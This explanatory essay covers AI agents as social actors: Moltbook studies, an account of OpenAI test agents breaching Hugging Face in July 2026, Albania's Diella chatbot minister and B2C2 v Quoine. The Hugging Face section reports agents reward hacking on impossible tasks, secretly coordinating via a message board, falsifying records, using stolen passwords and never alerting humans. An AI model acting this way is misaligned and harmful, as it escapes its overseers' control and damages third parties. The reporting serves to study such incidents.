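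On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, whose team would join its Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Meta expected the deal to open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", according to AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook the social network for AI agents* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days of activity, shows no visible change in posting or commenting around that date.

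### How much of it people prompted

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database unprotected, and that only about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same fault let people post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several widely shared screenshots came from accounts that people used for marketing, or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

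Li used the timing of posts to try to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average, a ratio known as the coefficient of variation. An account that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a ratio of about 0.18, while one that waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has a ratio of about 1.3, though both average 4 hours. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence.

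Of the 55,932 agents in two weeks of data, only 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. About 15 per cent of these counted as autonomous and 55 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes and found that none of the themes started with an account with clearly regular timing. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from one in the middle range. Posts about "my human" followed a suggestion in the site's own SKILL.md file, and the origin of the private language remained unclear.

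The percentages are less certain than they look. Li's main check on them was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in the preprint that irregular accounts returned first, making up 88 per cent of those posting in the first six hours. But Li also says that agents on a schedule resumed before human operators did, and cites a jump in the autonomous share over the following three days. Timing also showed no relation to promotional content or to the characteristics of the owners' accounts. An agent can post irregularly because its computer was off, and even when a person prompted a post, the agent may have written it.

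Four of the themes, including Crustafarianism and the manifestos, declined after the shutdown, which Li also treats as a sign that they depended on people. This is poor evidence, because topics lose popularity on any forum. The absurd tone of the Crustafarian founding post is equally poor evidence that a person wrote it, since language models write absurd religious announcements well when asked.

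There is firmer evidence of human involvement. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of all comments in the first part of the data, nearly all on a single day, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Activity on the site also rose modestly at hours that probably match the operators' daytime. These findings are reason not to cite Moltbook's religion or manifestos as something agents came up with unprompted, but they do not show that people wrote most of the site.

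### Did the agents influence one another?

A convention requires agents to change in response to others. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the meaning of Moltbook posts over time. The average topic soon became stable, but individual posts did not grow more alike. Agents mostly ignored votes and replies, and no account or post kept a lasting influence. The researchers call this "interaction without influence". In the timing study, agents that received a comment from another agent commented back in only about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks.

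*Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict limits in Moltbook's instructions changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored guidance. It attributes traits that persisted, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, to the underlying models. On this account, agents on the site often resemble one another because they share a model or a set of instructions, and a visitor could easily mistake the resemblance for a shared culture.

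*MoltNet* (2026) reached a different conclusion after following 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others departed from them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the activity of about 185,000 agents showed many of the statistical patterns of human forums.

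These findings may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. An agent that reads a hostile thread before replying can match its tone without retaining anything afterwards, so tone can spread within a thread even if agents don't change over weeks. Activity can also follow statistical patterns without agents having a lasting influence on one another. The response to upvotes is harder to reconcile with agents that ignore feedback, but one possible explanation is that owners tell their agents to write more after a popular post. Moltbook could test this by giving extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts and checking whether the agents that wrote them change their behavior without recent instructions from their owners.

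### Conventions, norms and sanctions

In the naming game, the researchers knew every agent's model, instructions and record, so they could trace a group's bias to the third game. But the agents only chose between words, and they earned points for matching. Agents on Moltbook wrote about anything, for reasons that outsiders mostly could not see, and had no comparable reward for agreeing. The lack of influence among agents on Moltbook therefore does not contradict the laboratory result. Agents with a common task can also coordinate outside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the company Hugging Face.

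Agents also give up nothing by agreeing on a letter, whereas many useful rules require someone to give something up, such as the chance to fill a forum with advertisements. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, including Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, define social norms as collective patterns of sanctioning in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021). In the naming game, the 50-point penalty came from the rules and applied equally to both players, so no agent sanctioned another. In the 2021 experiment, agents could see every punishment in the group, and each learned to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved. Norms emerged under these conditions, but the designers had given each agent a motive to punish as the group did.

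Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied the benefits of such punishment in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that was hard to identify because its harm was delayed. Agents learned to avoid it better when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. A pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped further in the middle stages of training, since it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules.

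A rule enforced by sanctions can still be a bad one. The pricing programs learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, although they were not programmed to punish, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

Agents on Moltbook could sanction each other by voting and objecting, but most of the evidence suggests that objections did little to change offenders' behaviour for long. One person could also run hundreds of accounts, so suspending one had little effect on the owner. An owner can rewrite an agent's personality file in a minute, so a sanction that reaches the owner is likely to change the agent's behaviour more than replies from other agents would.

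## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. But the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and for five days they divided up work, made rules for settling conflicts and copied one another's methods. Researchers had looked for this kind of mutual influence among the agents on Moltbook and mostly failed to find it.

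There are three main first-hand accounts of the attack. Hugging Face published its disclosure before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

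### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model to find out how dangerous the model's hacking skills could be and which safeguards the model needs. For these tests, OpenAI therefore switches off the filters that normally block hacking.

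Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Some tasks were impossible to solve because their flaw could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share of such tasks at 30 to 40 per cent. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

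### Earlier warnings

Agents had improvised a message board before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the notes and to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

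The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of it. The company replaced the service, which erased all the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

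Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

### What the agents shared, and how they divided the work

That evening an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About half of the items that METR could sort were for sharing information or ideas, and about a quarter were requests.

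Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a second check would review the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed that check, yet much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past it.

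About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It gave out hundreds of assignments of three kinds: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, altering the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

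The agents also developed conventions for working together. A job could have an "owner", and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A second agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put a copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, several began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 eventually did so.

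Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, sometimes by putting considerable pressure on them. One volunteer tried a step that might crash its machine and never posted again, and the others then warned against repeating it. METR describes this as altruism towards the "collective", the agents' own word. However, a number of the volunteers had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and assumed that their own score was lost, which makes their volunteering a little less striking.

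### The attack, and who noticed it

The coordinator did not start the attack. PHASEONE10841 had asked whether anyone could get into a restricted data set on Hugging Face, and on 10 July another agent found working passwords that users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part. Over the next two days the agents reached further into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and four private code repositories.

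Many of the agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data sets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

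OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July about agents that were by then breaking into the company's internal systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the passwords as ones it had replaced after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

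### Did any agent object?

METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents showed some restraint. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring them with stolen access. A third wanted to e-mail the owner of a restricted data set and asked the board for consent. A fourth, the agent that had found the passwords, vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person. The third obeyed because the veto came through the board's own rules.

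No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had no way to report, though they did not look for one. Some reported their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### Why they attacked

METR had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

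| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The scoring was the main reason for about 60 of them, and the search for solutions or earlier records was the main reason for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the second reason more, describing agents that were looking for answers online. METR's reading fits the circumstances better, since the agents could already calculate every flag and many were sure that their task had no proper solution. But the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent may have wanted an old record to see how someone had scored it.

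### Training, imitation or a faulty test

The attack was attempted reward hacking on a large scale. Three explanations for it are in circulation, and they lead to different remedies.

One explanation is that training had taught the agents to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. As training went on, agents also probed their surroundings beyond permitted limits more often. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents were meant to cooperate through an official tool.

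On 6 July OpenAI erased every note the agents had left on their message board, yet a new board existed two days later. This is further evidence that their habit of using a board did not depend on the notes. The habit had presumably reached the weights, because the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was available.

Another explanation is that agents imitated one another. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within a day, and some cited their peers as a reason. Some borrowing is well documented. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and about eight hours later another examined a similar one and wrote that it would use the new convention. However, a different agent had invented the same kind of mailbox earlier without anyone noticing, so agents can also act alike because they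 are copies of the same model. The agents who joined the attack had also just learned that it was possible, which could have drawn them in even if their peers' behaviour didn't influence them. Imitation also can't explain why PHASEONE10841 was looking for a way to cheat before it knew of any board.

The third explanation is the test itself. The 198 unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the total but made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally have, and their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face.

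These faults explain which agents looked for another route and why nobody stopped them, but not the route they took. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and an agent with an impossible task could have reported the problem. Training is the best available explanation for why so many did something else, though OpenAI's evidence shows only a correlation. The message board then let agents combine their separate attempts at cheating by pooling discoveries and running experiments that no agent would have survived alone. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from peers.

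Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that the cause was not unique to OpenAI. In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. METR mentions that incidents involving other companies' agents have also included improvised message boards. OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

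### What the records cannot settle

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. It estimates that these cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified. Every case the investigators found was an obvious small test, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. When the agents reasoned about the falsification, they considered the automatic scorer and hardly ever people, although some gave Hugging Face misleading descriptions of what they were uploading.

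Nobody could read that much text in six days, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled METR on purpose.

The transcripts also don't show which of the three explanations is right. They include only agents that had found the board, so nobody can compare these agents with others that had the same tasks but never saw it. The agents' written reasons may also differ from what caused their actions. METR could not run the research model again because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Only OpenAI could give versions of that model from different stages of training the same impossible tasks, some with a message board and some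 without, and count how many broke the rules.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The dates it set excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation, METR had argued that such inquiries should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That question was outside the agreed scope, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone.

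### Whom the institutions addressed

For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the only known culprit was an AI agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had not said who was responsible or what kind of model the attacker had used. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also named an autonomous agent as the cause.

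Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His engineers still talked about the software as an actor. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. He spoke of one agent, while METR counted about 700.

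OpenAI treated the agents as both intruders and faulty products. Its security staff deleted the accounts the agents had created and cut off their access. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got round internet restrictions. Along with the pauses, which changed what the models could do, OpenAI made promises about its own conduct, including a rule that staff should normally halt an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

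In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, 2026). At the end of the month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the agency's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Neither inquiry treats the agents as parties.

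A criminal case would be difficult because the main American law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. The agents wrote that they knew they had no permission, but a court cannot try them. A civil claim could avoid this problem if it were based on carelessness by OpenAI rather than intent. The chains of thought would then probably matter less than the advice given on 27 June, when staff knew about the message board and let the test continue.

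## An AI system named as a government minister: Albania's Diella

Diella, a chatbot, has held the title of minister in Albania since September 2025, but there is little sign that it has decided anything. Its name comes from the Albanian word for sun, and it began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said Diella would take over public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money, and rid the process of corruption.

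### From help desk to cabinet

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Diella launched in January 2025 as a text chatbot that directed people to the right online service. A later version could speak and appeared as an animated figure in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. The government's official profile, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. The portal's existing software still produced those documents.

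On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. He said this would make them "100 per cent" free of corruption, Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported. Procurement had long been a source of scandals in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's later explanation to the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, while Albania is "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is hard. Rama is right that a program has no relatives to favour, but people who do have relatives choose its criteria and data and can change both.

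The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement did. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree that appointed Rama and gave him "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the 16 cabinet members. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) pointed out that Diella was not among them. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. The government's website nevertheless lists Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence.

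Three days after the second decree, Rama brought Diella to parliament. He argued that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, so it could use his speaking time (Koha, *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). He then played a video in which the avatar promised "not to replace people, but to help them" and answered the constitutional objection by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. The session ended after 25 minutes, with 82 votes for the new government and none of the usual debate on its programme. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, since the opposition ended up debating an avatar. In October, Rama said Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning digital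 assistants for members of parliament.

### What Diella does

Diella can now do more on e-Albania than it could in 2025. On 31 October 2026 Rama presented version 4.0, which carries out 19 services in response to a spoken request (Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*). *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes how someone gets a pension certificate. The person says what they want, and Diella identifies the service and opens the form. It asks whether the certificate is for use in Albania or abroad, fills in the information the state already holds, requests anything missing and produces the document. This is useful, especially for older people who find the website difficult.

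There is much less evidence of Diella's work in procurement. A year after the announcement, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of AKSHI called the project "still in development", according to Pérez. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement, which is to appear in the following year's budget. Artificial intelligence would analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business, so that companies no longer had to gather paperwork for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Even if the plan is carried out in full, Diella would be doing far less than awarding every tender.

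A month after Diella's appointment, DW reported that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's models Diella uses. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

Nothing made public suggests that Diella learns from the results of its own actions. Like those of most deployed chatbots, its weights probably stay fixed during use, and its new abilities arrived with new versions from its developers. To learn procurement from experience, Diella would need a record of the contracts it had helped to award and how they turned out. The project is still in development, so such a record probably does not exist.

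The published results are counts of use. In another video, also from November 2026, the government claimed through Diella's script more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 sealed documents since January 2025, and about 20,000 interactions a day with the new version (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). These figures suggest that many people use the assistant, but they don't show how well it serves them, because someone who has to ask three times adds three interactions. They also don't show whether Diella has affected corruption. To judge that, it would help to know how many companies bid for each contract, how often only one does, and whether either number changed after Diella became involved.

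Rama has also changed his emphasis. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. Diella was already making public services more accessible before it became a minister.

### The agency and the actress

Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged tender rigging and links to a criminal group. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, found that Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts, according to a summary in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. Nobody had been convicted by early September 2026. There is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for irregularities (ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)).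 If the allegations are true, they still damage Rama's argument that software would take tenders out of the hands of corruptible people, because the people suspected of rigging tenders were in charge of the software.

The actress Anila Bisha sued in February 2026 over the use of her image for Diella. She had agreed to the use of her face and voice on e-Albania, in a contract that ended on 31 December 2025, but says she never agreed to play a minister (Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026)). She is seeking 1 million euros in damages. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) lists the Council of Ministers among the defendants. A government spokeswoman called the suit nonsense but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Τα Νέα reported in March that the administrative court in Tirana had refused to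 order Diella's immediate suspension but let the case proceed. In Telegrafi's *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column written in Diella's voice in September, Diella boasts of having won, but satire is weak evidence of the outcome.

Bisha told Reuters that strangers in the street now call her Diella and think she is a member of the government. Because of the title, some people evidently believed there was a minister and assumed it was Bisha, the only person they could see.

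### The constitutional challenge

The main legal objection is that a minister has to be a human being. DW reported that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that ministers answer to citizens, which no algorithm can do. The opposition Democratic Party also argued that only parliament can create a ministry, so the president had exceeded his powers (NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025)). Thirty-nine of the party's deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of both decrees.

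The court rejected the deputies' request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court did not rule on the substance. The disputed passages concerned one named office-holder, Rama, and set no general rule, so the judges could not review them as they would a law. The deputies had also failed to show that the president had taken any of their powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the decision does not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

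The judges nevertheless described Diella as an artificial intelligence platform that had no legal personality, could not act independently and had not been appointed to the cabinet by anyone. According to the passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. Since Diella was not legally a minister, the government could keep it in place.

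The court also set limits for officials who use artificial intelligence. It said a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds the power remains responsible for how they use the tool, and can't use the technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants a clear legal basis, human supervision, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The judges also called Diella an instrument for processing procurement data, but this describes its intended purpose and is poor evidence that anyone was using it that way yet.

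Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image and conflicted with the law on how the government is organised. They have a point, because the majority left a misleading title in use. The title does little harm while Diella helps people obtain pension certificates. It would do more harm if a company that lost a contract believed a minister had assessed its bid, when the law holds an unnamed official responsible.

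### What political office requires

A minister's title normally comes with several other things, and each of them can be checked separately.

| Requirement | Does Diella have it? | Who has it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate, meaning an appointment that goes back to the voters | No. The decrees name Diella but do not appoint it to the cabinet | Rama, whom the president appointed and parliament approved |
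| Authority to decide | No. The court ruled that a tool cannot acquire an official's powers | The officials to whom the law gives each decision |
| A duty to answer to parliament | No. It delivered a recorded speech and took no questions | Rama, who is responsible for its functioning |
| Removal from office | Not in the usual sense. The government can switch it off, but it holds no office | Parliament can vote Rama out |
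| Sanction for misconduct | No. It has no money, liberty or career to lose | The official who relied on it |

Rama could let Diella answer deputies' questions live, which would make it look more like a minister but would not make it accountable. Answering questions in parliament makes a minister accountable only if deputies can act on a bad answer, and nothing they could do to Diella would matter to it. They could remove Rama, but a prime minister with a secure majority has little to fear from a chatbot's mistakes.

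Earlier projects asked voters to give an AI system a mandate. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates the idea of replacing politicians with AI to at least 2017. In Britain's July 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with the public. Endacott was the legal candidate and promised to vote in parliament as the system's users decided. He received 179 votes. In Denmark, artists founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot, Leader Lars, as its figurehead. The chatbot drew on the writings of small Danish parties, and the founders hoped to represent people who don't vote. The party fell far short of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to stand in that year's election.

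Endacott's plan would have given the software more influence than Diella has shown, because he meant to let its users direct a real vote. But both earlier projects needed the support of voters or signatories and did not get it. Diella needed no such support, because the prime minister could announce its title by himself. The decrees did not have to give it legal status, as company law might for a business.

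### A title without the power

Unlike the other systems described so far, Diella has shown no evident capacity to exceed its design. It has done less than its designers promised, and it is not known to have found an unforeseen strategy, hacked its reward or developed a goal of its own. Facebook's feed, by contrast, had no official role in politics but changed how political parties wrote their messages.

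Diella also hardly qualifies as a social actor in politics, although people talked about it as one. The opposition's protest was a response to Rama. Nobody in parliament needed to predict what Diella would do next, because its speech was a recording that Rama had chosen to play. A pensioner who asks it for a certificate has a better reason to treat it as a partner in an exchange, because the pensioner waits for its question and answers accordingly. Diella's role in parliament fits fairly well with Teubner's guess in 2007 that software agents would probably not enter politics.

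That could change if the procurement plans go ahead, though Diella's title would have little to do with it. Suppose Diella gives each bid a risk score and an official makes the final decision. If officials reject every bid with a high score because following the score is safer for their careers, then the score determines the outcome, even if the law leaves the decision to the official. Companies would write their bids to get low scores. The people who set the scoring, who currently work for an agency under investigation, would have considerable influence over public contracts. To check whether this was happening, an auditor would need a log of every score and final decision, showing how often officials overruled the system and why.

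## Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts: B2C2 v Quoine and the law since

Albania's Constitutional Court held officials responsible for the tools they use. Contract law treats companies in much the same way, so a firm usually can't escape an order because its computer placed it. But some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew when it made the contract, and when two programs trade unattended, neither owner knows about the trade as it happens. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem for programs that did not learn. The judges relied on that fact, so their answer may not work for programs that do learn.

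### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program read prices on other exchanges and placed orders based on them. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. No error messages appeared because the setting that triggered them was off.

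Over the next six days, other customers used up most of the remaining orders. The exchange's software used the orders still available to calculate whether customers could repay their loans. With so few left, it flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as customers who might be unable to repay. It then began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.

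That price soon came from B2C2, an English company whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading program. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at or just below 10 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software had sold some 3,000 in its name without checking that it had them.

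Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued and won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that customers had not received enough notice of the statement for it to become part of their contract.

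### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main remaining defence was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

A mistake about the background to a contract usually doesn't release a party from it. The judges illustrated this with *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. A seller who notices that the buyer believes this can stay silent and still hold him to the purchase, unless the seller knows the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats.

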